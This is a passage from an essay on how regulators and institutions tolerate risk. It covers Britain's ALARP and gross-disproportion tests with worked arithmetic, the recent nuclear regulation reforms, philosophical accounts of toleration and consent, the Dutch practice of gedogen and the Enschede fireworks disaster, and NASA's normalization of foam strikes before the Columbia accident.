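Most risks that matter to regulators fall in the middle region, so regulators mostly have to decide when an operator has done enough. In the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to prevent it. The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

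HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that operators must adopt a precaution unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They may therefore have to pay more than the precaution is worth, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only when its benefits exceed its costs. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

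Harder cases need arithmetic. Suppose that 200 people live near a smaller chlorine store in another town, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance every year of dying in a leak. The expected toll is

$$200 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 0.004 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

A new containment system would halve the risk for 30 years. It would avert 0.002 expected deaths a year, or 0.06 over its lifetime. If we value averting one death at £2 million (an illustrative figure), the gain in safety is

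$$0.06 \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £120{,}000.$$

Suppose a cost is grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the gain. Three times the gain is £360,000 here, so the operator must install the system if it costs £300,000, but not if it costs £1 million.

The answer depends heavily on the factor of three. The withdrawn guidance assumed that this factor is at least 1 in the tolerable region and rises with the danger, and it mentioned a suggested maximum of 10. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £1.2 million, so even the £1 million system would be compulsory. HSE says in its principles for inspectors that it has no formula for the factor, and that operators and inspectors must argue each case on its circumstances.

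HSE's inspectors ignore a company's size and finances when they judge whether a risk is ALARP. The directors who said they couldn't afford a third valve would therefore have to show that it would cost far too much for the safety it would add.

According to the guidance for chemical sites, an operator should ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then "Why have I not done it?" These questions are close to a test for toleration. The first establishes whether the operator has the power to reduce the risk, and in most cases it can do more without closing the plant. The second asks why it has held back, so an operator who has answered both can't honestly claim to be resigned to the risk.

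The cost of acting also explains why HSE applies a stricter limit to most new housing near a chemical plant than to people who already live there. The people in this example face a chance of 1 in 50,000, or 20 in a million, which is well within the limit of 100 in a million for the public. But if a builder wanted to put new houses on the same spot, HSE would advise the council to refuse, because its limit for most new housing is 10 in a million. The gas would be just as poisonous to the new residents as to the old ones, but HSE explains that it is relatively cheap to stop houses that nobody has built yet.

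### Three regions and three realms

HSE's regions resemble Forst's realms of what a person agrees with, what she objects to but tolerates, and what she won't tolerate. The tolerable region corresponds to what she objects to but tolerates, and the unacceptable region to what she won't tolerate, though HSE may allow a dangerous activity in the unacceptable region to continue for exceptional reasons.

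HSE's broadly acceptable region doesn't match endorsement on Forst's scale. Tom agrees with disinfecting the town's water, but nobody agrees in that sense with a one in a million chance of being gassed. HSE compares such risks to those that people regard as insignificant or trivial in their daily lives, which is how Ivan feels about the store. Toleration on HSE's scale therefore lies between refusal and indifference, rather than between refusal and endorsement as on Forst's.

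In both schemes, something can stop being tolerable even if the danger stays the same. Forst's realms depend on a person's reasons, which can stop applying. HSE's regions depend mainly on how bad a risk is, but HSE also requires that somebody has assessed the risk properly, made it ALARP, and reviews it from time to time. If the operator stopped reviewing the store, HSE should no longer call the risk tolerable, even if a leak were no more likely than before.

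### Does a tolerable risk need anyone to tolerate it?

HSE's definition resembles Cohen's in several ways. It does not cover Nora, who has never heard of the risk, and it explicitly excludes Ivan, because tolerating a risk does not mean treating it as "something we might ignore". The regulator leaves alone the residual risk, which in the smaller town includes the danger that the £1 million system would have removed.

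The condition that people hold back on principle is harder to apply. HSE's reason for living with a risk is the benefits, and its 2001 list of these includes jobs, lower production costs, personal convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. Keeping the town's water clean could be a principled reason, but on Cohen's account a company's wish to cut its own costs could not. It also matters who gets the benefits. In HSE's example, a dam endangers the people nearby, while people further away share what it provides.

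Under ALARP, a regulator declines to make someone else pay a sum out of all proportion to the good it would do, which could be a principle of fairness. This may sound like the reasoning of Cohen's parent, who thinks that stopping a child from smoking isn't worth the effort, but the regulator has a better reason because it isn't sparing itself any effort. An operator that stops spending on safety at the same point to save its own money doesn't have the regulator's reason.

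HSE's definition differs most from Cohen's on power. The phrase "if and as we can" leaves open whether "we" can do anything. The operator usually can, and so can the inspectors, who may refuse a nuclear site its licence or order changes to the plant. But HSE acknowledges that once society regulates a risk, the individuals who bear it no longer make the decision. Its definition doesn't require Rosa to believe that she could get the store closed, so a risk could be tolerable in HSE's sense even if everyone exposed to it was merely enduring it.

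HSE sometimes uses "accepted" even where the regulator lacks power. Its 1992 edition mentions that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain. It describes the risk from these reactors, and from Britain's existing ones, as "in effect one which exists and is accepted". British inspectors could order improvements to a British reactor or shut it down, but they could do neither in France, so "accepted" sounds much more like resignation when applied to the French reactors.

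HSE could answer that the people exposed to a risk have power collectively. It wrote that the final judgement about a risk belongs to those who have to bear it, not to experts alone, and that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. Inquiries like Layfield's were part of that process. Rosa has a small share in this collective power, but she doesn't believe in it, and Cohen's condition concerns what she believes.

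The difficulty mostly disappears if we read "tolerable" as a regulator's judgment that people can reasonably be asked to live with a risk. The word works like "edible", which describes a mushroom that is fit to eat, whether or not anybody has eaten it. We would still have to ask people to learn whether they tolerate the risk.

### Targets and false precision

Publishing limits could lead operators to treat them as targets. If the law lets a plant expose its neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, its owner might see no reason to pay for anything better. This criticism would be fair if operators only had to meet the limit, but HSE replies that British law requires them to go below it wherever that is reasonably practicable. There is some evidence that they do. In 1999/2000 the yearly chance of being killed at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying,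 against a limit of 1 in 1,000.

HSE concluded that its limits "rarely bite". That is reassuring about safety, but it means regulators seldom decide cases by applying the published numbers. They mostly decide whether the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. There is no published number for gross disproportion, so residents can't check these decisions as easily as they could check a limit.

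The calculations also look more exact than they are. In the smaller town, suppose each resident's true risk is 1 in 15,000 instead of 1 in 50,000. The gain from halving it rises from £120,000 to £400,000, and multiplying that by a factor of 3 makes the £1 million system compulsory. An error of that size is quite possible. HSE says that some of its estimates for major accidents may be too high by a factor of up to ten, because engineers prefer to err on the side of caution.

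HSE made much the same criticism itself. It warned in 1992 that a full cost-benefit analysis can give an impression of "spurious precision" and present the public with an "impenetrable 'black box'". Its nuclear inspectors had found only a limited use for such calculations. HSE recommends testing how far the answer changes when the assumptions do, and it usually relies on good practice instead of a fresh calculation. This seems sensible for ordinary machinery. It helps less with a new technology, for which nobody yet knows what good practice is. (AI developers who set thresholds for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem.)

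### What the nuclear reforms have changed

Critics have recently complained that British regulators push nuclear risks down too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group set up by the prime minister, wrote in its interim report that many people in the field thought current interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encouraged a culture of risk aversion and added cost and delay.

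The taskforce's chairman, the economist John Fingleton, delivered its final report that November. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The recommendation fits HSE's old view that Parliament and the public should weigh nuclear power's benefits against its dangers. But it would give the decision to ministers who are trying to get reactors built faster.

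The review also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, based on several considerations. (The law firm Burges Salmon says it had suggested substantively the same test to the taskforce.) The review doesn't cover chlorine stores, but the smaller town can illustrate what such a change could do. If "proportionate" came to mean that a precaution must be worth at least what it costs, the factor would fall from 3 to 1, and the operator would no longer have to spend £300,000 to gain £120,000 worth of safety. The new test may be stricter than that, since it considers more than cost.

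The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over nuclear safety from HSE, reported that in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations (reposted by nuclear-news as *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). Ministers expected to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a research group, had found significant progress on only ten recommendations. Some important clarifications, including on how the government defines risk, were more than 90 days late.

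ONR has meanwhile published a policy on how its inspectors use good practice, which it says doesn't lower safety standards. It is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear plants, and expects to publish the final version in December 2026. Outside the nuclear industry, HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability scheme. The old numerical limits therefore still seem to apply, and what counts as a tolerable nuclear risk probably won't change until the government publishes its overdue definitions.

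## Can an institution tolerate a risk, and on whose behalf?

Tom dreads the gas, thinks he could get the store closed, and holds back because he respects the inquiry. The council that licenses the store might also say it tolerates the danger, but a council is a set of offices and rules. Individual councillors can dread a leak, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for the council to dread one. If only people can have objections and beliefs, saying that a government or a company tolerates a risk is at best a figure of speech.

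### Policies, rules and public statements

Cohen writes that a state has no intentions, so when we talk about a state tolerating something, we are talking about its policies, which may have principles behind them. We can therefore still say that the council tolerates the store. But this doesn't help us tell toleration from indifference, because a policy of putting up with the store and a policy of ignoring it both leave the store open.

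Jones (2007), in *Making Sense of Political Toleration*, suggests asking whether a society's arrangements are tolerant, rather than whether its rulers are. In *Legalising Toleration*, Jones (2012) explains that institutions pose a difficulty because laws can't disapprove of anything or wield power; they are only instruments of somebody's power. He imagines one society whose laws guarantee everyone's freedom of religion, and another with no such laws, where some people leave a rival faith alone while others attack its members. If toleration happens only when somebody who is free to persecute holds back, the violent society contains more toleration than the peaceful one. Jones calls this conclusion "plainly fatuous". He avoids it by saying that people who make laws guaranteeing religious freedom ensure that citizens tolerate one another, without tolerating anyone themselves.

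This works less well for risks. Under a law on religious freedom, each citizen gives up interfering with others and gets the same protection in return. A law that stopped residents from blocking the gates of a licensed chlorine store would protect the operator from the residents, but not the residents from the gas. Jones also thinks an issue isn't about toleration if it forces a choice between options that can't coexist. Catholics and Protestants can each go to their own church, but the store can't be both at the end of Tom's road and somewhere else. Jones may be right that no law could satisfy both sides. Still, somebody has to decide whether to use the council's power against the store, and we can ask about that person's objection and reasons as we did about Tom's.

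Lægaard (2015), in *Attitudinal Analyses of Toleration and Respect and the Problem of Institutional Applicability*, keeps closer to the usual conditions. He agrees that states can't have attitudes, and he rejects two easy solutions to this problem. The first treats an official's feelings as the state's because she acts on its behalf. The second equates a state's attitude with its behaviour, which fails because the attitude is supposed to be a reason for the behaviour, and behaviour can't be a reason for itself.

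Lægaard suggests looking at what an institution does and says in public. A state may campaign against smoking but not ban it, on the grounds that citizens are responsible for their own lives. That state has expressed disapproval, held back and given a reason. The reason must also have affected the decision, since otherwise announcing it is only a gesture. Lægaard also allows a looser version, which requires only that the state would interfere if it had no reason to hold back, even if it has expressed no disapproval. He is more cautious about inferring disapproval from what a state supports. A state with an official church doesn't necessarily oppose other religions, and a council that pays for ultraviolet lamps at one waterworks doesn't necessarily object to chlorine at the next.

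If we apply this to a risk, three kinds of record can stand in for what goes on in Tom's head:

- For his objection: a recorded finding that the danger is bad enough to be worth removing.
- For his belief that he could act: a rule that gives somebody the authority to stop the activity, and that she knows about.
- For his principle: published grounds for not using that authority.

### When the minutes and the members disagree

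Some philosophers think that groups can have beliefs and aims in a more literal sense. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, defends this view, which he and Christian List later developed into a book. One of his examples happens to be about safety. Three employees own a company, and they have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay. They then judge as follows:

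| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three owners oppose giving up the pay rise, but a majority accepts each of the reasons for doing it. If a chairman holds a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the company will buy protection that none of its owners would have voted for.

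Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't go on contradicting itself, so it has to make its judgements consistent as a group, even when they differ from what its members think. He believes that groups that do this have minds of their own. If he is right, a company could literally believe that a danger is serious and that the company could reduce it.

Whether or not companies have minds, the example matters more here for what it implies about official records. Suppose the owners vote only on the last question and keep the money. Honest minutes would record a serious danger, a remedy that works and a price the owners can bear, but no reason for doing nothing. The owners would be tempted to remove the inconsistency. Pettit points out that a group can also do this by keeping its conclusion and giving up one of the premises, so they could minute that the danger isn't serious, although two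 of them think it is. Or A might see where the votes are heading and, to save his pay, say that the danger isn't serious. Since B sincerely believes this, the minutes would then show a majority for that view.

Anyone who read that finding would think the company was like Ivan, but two of its three owners are more like the parent who didn't think stopping his child's smoking was worth the effort. A finding is therefore better evidence if someone who doesn't make the decision wrote it before anyone knew what the decision would be.

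### Officials who sign for a risk

Many organisations have formal procedures for accepting risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose vocabulary many companies use, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and notes that accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review. The word "informed" excludes Nora. But Ivan could make an informed decision to take a risk that doesn't bother him, so accepting a risk in ISO's sense isn't the same as tolerating it.

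The United States armed forces use a more detailed procedure, the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Engineers developing an aircraft, for example, list its hazards and rate each one by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They try to design each hazard out before relying on guards, warnings or training. An official must then accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under Defense Department policy, the project's manager can accept a low or medium risk, a more senior executive must accept a serious one, and only the service's head of acquisition can accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the aircraft must also formally agree.

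American federal agencies do something similar for their computer systems under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A senior "authorizing official" reads an assessment of the system's weaknesses and the plan for fixing them, then decides whether to let the system run. She can get help with the paperwork, but she can't delegate the decision to accept the risk. Her authorisation comes with conditions, and it either expires on a set date or depends on continued monitoring.

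These procedures make up for much of what an institution lacks because it isn't a person. They produce a written finding about the danger and a named person with the authority to refuse. They also make it less likely that a risk will persist because everyone assumed somebody else had decided about it. The rule about rank helps with differences in power, because a project manager may feel he can't stop a programme his superiors want, whereas the head of acquisition can.

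But we can't tell from a signature why the official signed. She may have thought carefully about what the crew would gain from the aircraft, or she may have signed just to meet a deadline. She may also doubt that she could refuse. One way to check is to ask whether anyone in her post has ever refused, and what happened to them. If forty officials in a row have signed and the only one who hesitated was moved to another department, the officials may be unable to refuse in practice, and they may be as resigned as Rosa.

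The user representative can speak for the crew, but nobody in the procedure as described so far speaks for the people who live under the flight path.

### Who may tolerate a risk for somebody else?

Someone who tolerates her neighbour's religion has to put up with it herself, but an official who tolerates a risk often isn't exposed to it. In what Forst calls the permission conception of toleration, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs, provided the minority accepts the authority's dominant position. That relation has two parties, but when the council lets the operator keep its chlorine, there is a third, the people on Tom's street, who would breathe the gas if it leaked.

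A rule against ever exposing anyone else to danger without permission would be too strict. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm would still violate a person's rights. If any added risk counted, we couldn't drive through a town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests that each of us has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people, but that other considerations sometimes override this right. We then have to say when they override it, and who may decide that.

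**Actual consent.** The simplest answer is that the people exposed have agreed. Tom might agree to the store, Rosa wouldn't, and Nora can't until somebody tells her about it. The main objection is that requiring consent gives everyone a veto. Rosa could block the store, and a parent afraid of cholera could block untreated water, so the town could neither disinfect its water nor leave it alone. Consent is more realistic when the danger falls on a few people who can easily say no, such as the workers who volunteer to repair the tank.

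**Hypothetical consent.** Perhaps it is enough that people would have agreed under fair conditions. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing which position they would occupy in it. They disagreed about what such people would choose, and the difference matters for risks. Suppose that 200 of the town's 10,000 people live beside the store, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of dying in a leak, and that moving the store to open country would cost everyone in town £30 a year. Harsanyi's people assume that they are equally likely to be anyone, so each of them would put her own yearly chance of dying at

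$$\frac{200}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}.$$

If they valued preventing one death at £2 million, as in the earlier example, removing that chance would be worth £4 a year to each of them, so they would keep their £30 and leave the store where it was. Rawls's people know nothing about their chances of being anyone in particular, and they try to make the worst position as good as possible. If living beside the store is the worst position, they would probably move the store.

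So the town could claim hypothetical consent either for keeping the store or for moving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia goes further, objecting that people who face real risks know who they are, and that pretending otherwise doesn't seem to give us any new means of judging those risks. Rosa knows where she lives, and she could fairly add that she never agreed to anything.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the fact that we all endanger one another. I may drive past your house, and in return you may drive past mine. He extends this to exchanges of different risks and benefits. Exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Rosa bears the risk from the town's water, for example, while people on other streets may bear the risks of living near the sewage works or the airport.

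This idea explains why adding up expected deaths isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares giving one person a 90% chance of being killed with giving each of a hundred people a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have to choose the first, though most of us would think it unfair to that one person.

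The problem with fair exchange is that somebody has to judge whether it is fair. Roads are an easy case, because most people who face the danger also drive. But suppose Tom's street has the chlorine, the lorries and the sewage works, while the people on the hill have a park. The council could say, correctly, that everyone benefits from clean water, and conclude that the system works to the advantage of Tom's street. The residents there might reply that the people on the hill get the same water without any of the danger. Even if the exchange is fair, the residents of Tom's street may never have been asked about it.

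**Democratic authorisation.** Elected representatives, or a public inquiry they authorise, could make that judgement. Tom relies on this answer, and it fits HSE's view that experts alone shouldn't decide what is tolerable. It avoids the veto, since Rosa can lose a vote. But the 9,800 people who live elsewhere can also outvote the 200 who live beside the store every time. Some people who may be exposed have no vote, such as children, people in the next town if the wind changes, and people who aren't born yet.

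Forst's account of justification suggests a limit on what a majority may do. He thinks rules that bind people must rest on reasons that everyone affected could accept as free and equal persons. A majority might justify putting a risk at the minority's end of town because the ground is firmer there, but not because the majority has more people.

It seems best to combine democratic authorisation with fair exchange. Democratic authorisation settles who may decide, and fair exchange gives the people who lose the vote a standard to which they can hold the majority. Tom's inquiry seems reasonably good on authorisation, because he had his say and lost. We haven't heard what the street's residents got in return. If they got nothing, the council had the authority to decide but probably used it badly.

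### Accepted and acceptable

Even if everyone on the street accepted the store, the risk might still be unacceptable. Ibo van de Poel and Behnam Taebi, two philosophers of technology, both stress the difference between accepted and acceptable risks. We can investigate whether people in fact accept a risk with surveys or by looking for a signature, but to judge whether it is acceptable we have to answer the moral question of whether they should have to bear it.

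People may accept a risk that is morally unacceptable or reject one that is acceptable. A town might welcome a badly run plant because it has no other employer, or turn down a very safe one because of a rumour. Residents' opinions still matter to the moral question, because residents often know things that an outside ethicist doesn't, such as which road floods and would block an evacuation. Taebi argues that we need to study both what people accept and what is morally acceptable. Surveys of the people who live near a nuclear waste site now, for instance, can't include those who will live there in a thousand years.

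Formal procedures tend to blur the distinction. MIL-STD-882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further precautions, so the official makes a risk acceptable by being willing to sign for it. This helps engineers, who need to know when they can stop adding precautions. But a resident who reads that the risk is "acceptable" will probably think somebody has considered whether it is right for her to bear it, when perhaps nobody has.

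Whether someone tolerates something is a question of fact, separate from whether they should. Cohen's Joe tolerates his neighbour's rock-throwing, though he shouldn't. So when we read an acceptance statement, we have to ask both whether anyone is tolerating the risk and whether they are entitled to.

### What an acceptance statement should contain

Organisations often say only that they have "assessed and accepted" a risk. Readers would need eight pieces of information to judge for themselves. Five bear on whether the organisation is tolerating the risk at all. The other three bear only on whether the toleration is legitimate, meaning that the people who hold back from acting against the risk are entitled to do so.

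| What to look for | What its absence may mean | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk: the activity, the chance of harm, or what remains after precautions | The speaker is defending the benefits instead | Toleration |
| Evidence of an objection, such as a finding that the danger is worth removing | Indifference | Toleration |
| A stated power to stop or reduce the risk | Resignation | Toleration |
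| A decision by somebody who holds that power | Nobody decided | Toleration |
| Reasons for not using the power | Convenience, fear or self-interest | Toleration |
| A limit beyond which the speaker would act | The speaker will put up with anything | Legitimate toleration only |
| A date for reviewing the decision | The reasons may lapse without anyone noticing | Legitimate toleration only |
| Standing to speak for those exposed | The speaker is tolerating a danger to other people without their authority | Legitimate toleration only |

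Two of the conditions for toleration become stricter when the toleration must be legitimate. An official who wrongly thinks she has the authority to close the store can still tolerate it, as Maria tolerated Tina's lateness, but she can't legitimately decide the matter for the town. Legitimate toleration also needs a reason good enough to justify the danger, whereas any sincere principle of the right kind may be enough for toleration alone.

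The limit is harder to place, because Forst treats it as part of toleration itself. The table follows Cohen, whose definition doesn't require one.

Something left out of the statement may still exist. Tom tolerates the store although he has never published anything about it. But we can't ask a company what it thinks in the way we can ask him. If the only sign that a company objects to a risk is a worried email between two of its directors, the directors may be tolerating the risk, but it is hard to see what would make it true that the company is tolerating it.

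## The test applied to three official decisions to live with a risk

Dutch officials let a fireworks depot violate its permits for years, NASA kept flying the space shuttle although foam repeatedly hit it, and the British government ended its Covid restrictions in England while people were still catching the virus. In each case, officials knew something about a danger and allowed it to continue, and they or their investigators recorded enough for us to apply the eight-item checklist for acceptance statements.

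Two of the cases ended in disaster, but this doesn't prove that nobody cared, because a danger that people tolerate on principle can kill just as surely as one they ignore. We therefore have to go by what the officials knew and decided beforehand.

### The Dutch rules for leaving lawbreakers alone

The Dutch word *gedogen*, usually translated as "toleration", means that officials know somebody is breaking the law and don't enforce it. The best-known example is the coffee shop that sells small amounts of cannabis. These sales are illegal, but prosecutors don't prosecute shops that meet strict criteria, because the government thinks this protects public health better than full enforcement.

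In 1996 the cabinet sent parliament a paper on when *gedogen* is acceptable, "Grenzen aan gedogen" ("Limits to toleration"). It is in the Tweede Kamer's *Gedogen in Nederland* (1996), a file of the lower house. The cabinet set four conditions:

- Exceptional: enforcing the law would be plainly unfair, or would clearly serve the law's own purpose worse than holding back, or would damage some weightier interest.
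- Limited: the authority holds back as little as possible, in scope, in time or in both.
- Explicit: it decides in writing, after weighing the interests involved, and gives its reasons.
- Supervised: it keeps checking whether its reasons still hold, and courts or elected bodies can check the authority.

An authority that met these conditions would satisfy most of the checklist. But the Dutch word covers more than Cohen's toleration, because the cabinet also uses it for officials who can't enforce a law or don't want to. It calls unwillingness unacceptable by definition, since officials who disagree with a law shouldn't replace the lawmakers' judgement with their own. It also observes that officials who can't or won't enforce a law usually say nothing about it, which makes it harder for a neighbour to go to court. (Setting priorities doesn't count as *gedogen*. A police force that spends little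 time on parking offences isn't tolerating them.)

Two court cases in the paper concern farmers who hadn't covered their manure tanks. One farm was due to move soon, and the court held that the council should have taken this into account before threatening the farmer with penalties. The other farmer argued that a motorway might be widened and put him out of business. The court rejected this argument because nobody knew when the work would happen or whether he would have to close. So a business may deserve some patience if it is about to leave, but not if it only might leave some day.

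Van Heemst, Korthals and De Graaf (1997), in *Gedogen in Nederland*, proposed a parliamentary motion that called the cabinet's criteria usable and asked the government to say where it would work them out in detail. Meanwhile, the city of Enschede was deciding what to do about a fireworks company.

### The depot at Enschede

On 13 May 2000 a fire at SE Fireworks, a depot in the Roombeek district of Enschede, set off explosions that killed 22 people, four of them firefighters, and injured about 950. The city, the province and the national government appointed a commission under Marten Oosting, the Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp, to find out how this could have happened. *De vuurwerkramp* (2001), the commission's report, traces the authorities' dealings with the company back to 1976.

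That year the company began keeping fireworks in seven prefabricated concrete garages while it waited for proper bunkers. The mayor, as head of the police, wrote that he had no objection to this until the following April. Three more such letters followed. Each had an end date and conditions, including a limit on the quantity of fireworks. Apart from the words "no objection", the letters look like careful toleration, but the mayor wasn't the authority responsible for the permits, and the commission found that the letters had no lawful basis.

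In December 1979 the city gave the company a permit for the garages. DMKL, the army's materiel directorate, advised the city on explosives and had warned that garage M7 was badly placed and should be moved. The company had said it would keep only packaging there. The city allowed fireworks in M7 anyway and gave no reason for ignoring the advice. M7 was among the garages that exploded in 2000.

The garages also needed a building permit, which the company never requested and the city never asked about. The commission concedes that the relevant court rulings date from the early 1980s and later, so officials in 1976 had some excuse. The city would probably have had to refuse a permit, because the garages didn't resist fire well enough. The commission adds that the longer the city waited, the more it lost its right to order the company to remove them. The council's thirty-year contract had similarly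 reduced its power to act on the chlorine store.

In March 1991, after a fireworks explosion in Culemborg, a former employee faxed the police a detailed list of ways the company was breaking its permit. The police passed the list to the city, which did nothing. The commission thought the list was specific enough that the city should have checked it. Nobody had weighed the danger and decided not to intervene, so this was neglect, whatever we think of the mayor's letters.

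The city got another chance in November 1993, when its environmental officials visited the depot. They found that the kind and amount of fireworks no longer matched the permit. The company had started by supplying shops, but now stored mostly the larger fireworks that professionals use for displays. The officials told the company to apply for a new permit, but let nearly three years pass before it submitted a formal application. An official typed the final version of that application himself. It didn't specify whether the fireworks were for consumers or professionals, so nobody could use it to judge the danger to the neighbours.

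In August 1994 the officials explained their patience to DMKL by saying that it made no sense to make the company spend money on the garages when it was going to move. According to the Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp, there were hardly any concrete plans for a move then, and the city was preparing a zoning plan that would confirm the company's right to be there. Serious negotiations began only around 1998. In 1994 the company was therefore more like the farmer beside the motorway than the farmer who was about to leave.

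The company meanwhile added shipping containers full of fireworks. Its April 1997 permit allowed three, but an inspector found seven in June 1998. The city allowed 14 in July 1999, and there were 16 on the day of the disaster. Tom lost our trust when he kept raising the number of tonnes he would put up with, and the city likewise kept raising the number of containers it would accept.

Deliberate toleration could have begun again after the 1993 inspection, because the officials knew about the breach and could have acted against it. They could have written that closing the company at once would be unfair, so they would leave it alone until the next summer if it kept its stock below a certain weight. That would have come close to meeting the cabinet's later conditions. Instead they waited without deciding for how long.

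They also seem to have minded the breach of the law when they should have minded the danger. A new permit would make the company's storage legal, but the fireworks would be just as close to the houses. This is a weakness of *gedogen* as a model for living with risks, because an authority can end a breach it tolerates by changing the paperwork, without reducing the danger.

The city's best defence is that it relied on DMKL, which was both adviser and inspector, and which gave no strong warnings of danger to the surroundings. City officials may also have been short of time, and by the late 1990s the company really was preparing to leave. The commission lists these as possible explanations for the lack of enforcement, but says they don't justify it. It also thought that the officials who helped the company with its applications were too close to it to also police it.

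In defence of officials generally, the Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp says that people want the government to give businesses room and keep its distance, and then blame it for lacking the courage to enforce the rules as soon as something goes wrong. This is fair, but people who want less interference with business probably don't mean that fireworks should be kept in unapproved containers near their homes.

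### How foam became an accepted risk

The space shuttle's orbiter, the part that carried the crew, rode into space attached to a fuel tank covered in insulating foam. Pieces of foam came off in flight, some as small as popcorn and others as big as a briefcase. On 16 January 2003, a piece hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 81 seconds after launch. Sixteen days later, as PBS (2003) reported, hot gases got through the damaged heat shield as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

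NASA had objected to foam loss from the beginning. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* reports that the shuttle's designers were extremely worried about it, because parts of the heat shield were so delicate that pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. NASA therefore required a tank that wouldn't shed debris dangerous to the crew or the vehicle. That requirement is the kind of written objection we would hope to find in an institution's records.

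The tank never met the requirement. Columbia came back from its first flight in 1981 with so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have found it hard to clear the flight if they had known how much debris to expect.

In 1983 NASA recorded the first known loss of foam from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. It treated the loss as an anomaly that somebody had to resolve, but the shuttle had returned safely, and repairing the tiles seemed to be enough. By the early 1990s, engineers and managers were mostly treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem, asking how long it would take to get the tiles ready for the next flight instead of whether the foam could destroy the shuttle, as they had at first.

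A large piece of foam came off the same ramp in October 2002 and hit one of the booster rockets. Managers didn't classify this loss as an anomaly, although they had classified earlier ones that way. They asked for an investigation into the cause, but moved its deadline to after Columbia's flight. At the review before the next launch, the managers responsible for the tank argued that nothing about it had changed and that foam had never caused serious harm, so flying was no riskier than before.

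NASA had a formal category of "accepted risk". Officials were supposed to use it only for a threat that they knew and understood, could not eliminate completely, and thought unlikely to recur. Foam loss didn't qualify, because nobody fully understood its cause and it kept happening. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) estimates that foam may have come off on every mission, and that the left bipod ramp lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

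NASA's definition would be a poor test of toleration even if officials had applied it properly. It depends on whether they can eliminate a threat completely, though they may be able to reduce it a great deal or stop flying until they understand it. The board concluded that people at NASA had come to see foam loss as inevitable, as unlikely to be dangerous, or as an acceptable risk. The first view is resignation, and people who think foam loss is harmless have nothing to tolerate. Once NASA had called it an accepted risk, nobody had to say which of these views they held.

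### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how this can happen in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas burned through a rubber seal in one of its boosters. NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and Vaughan attributed its decision to keep flying to what she called the "normalization of deviance". She thought this was less dramatic and more worrying than many people's assumption that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board invited her to speak at one of its hearings.

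On her account, engineers notice something that departs from the design, study it, and conclude that there is enough margin for safety. They fly again, and the shuttle comes back. When it happens again, they compare it with the last flight they accepted rather than with the original design, so slightly worse damage looks like a small step. They may follow every rule as they do this. The warnings are also hard to interpret at the time, because a flight with damage may be followed by several without any.

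People can therefore gradually stop objecting to a risk without deciding to. Rosa might stop hating the chlorine store because years of failure have worn her out, while people at NASA stopped worrying because the flights kept succeeding.

The successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. The board identified six losses from the left bipod ramp before Columbia's last flight, and the shuttle had survived all of them. Suppose that each loss had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle. The probability of surviving six would be

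$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

So even with a danger that nobody would call acceptable, NASA was more likely than not to see six safe returns. (NASA didn't even know about all six, because nobody had noticed some of the losses at the time.)

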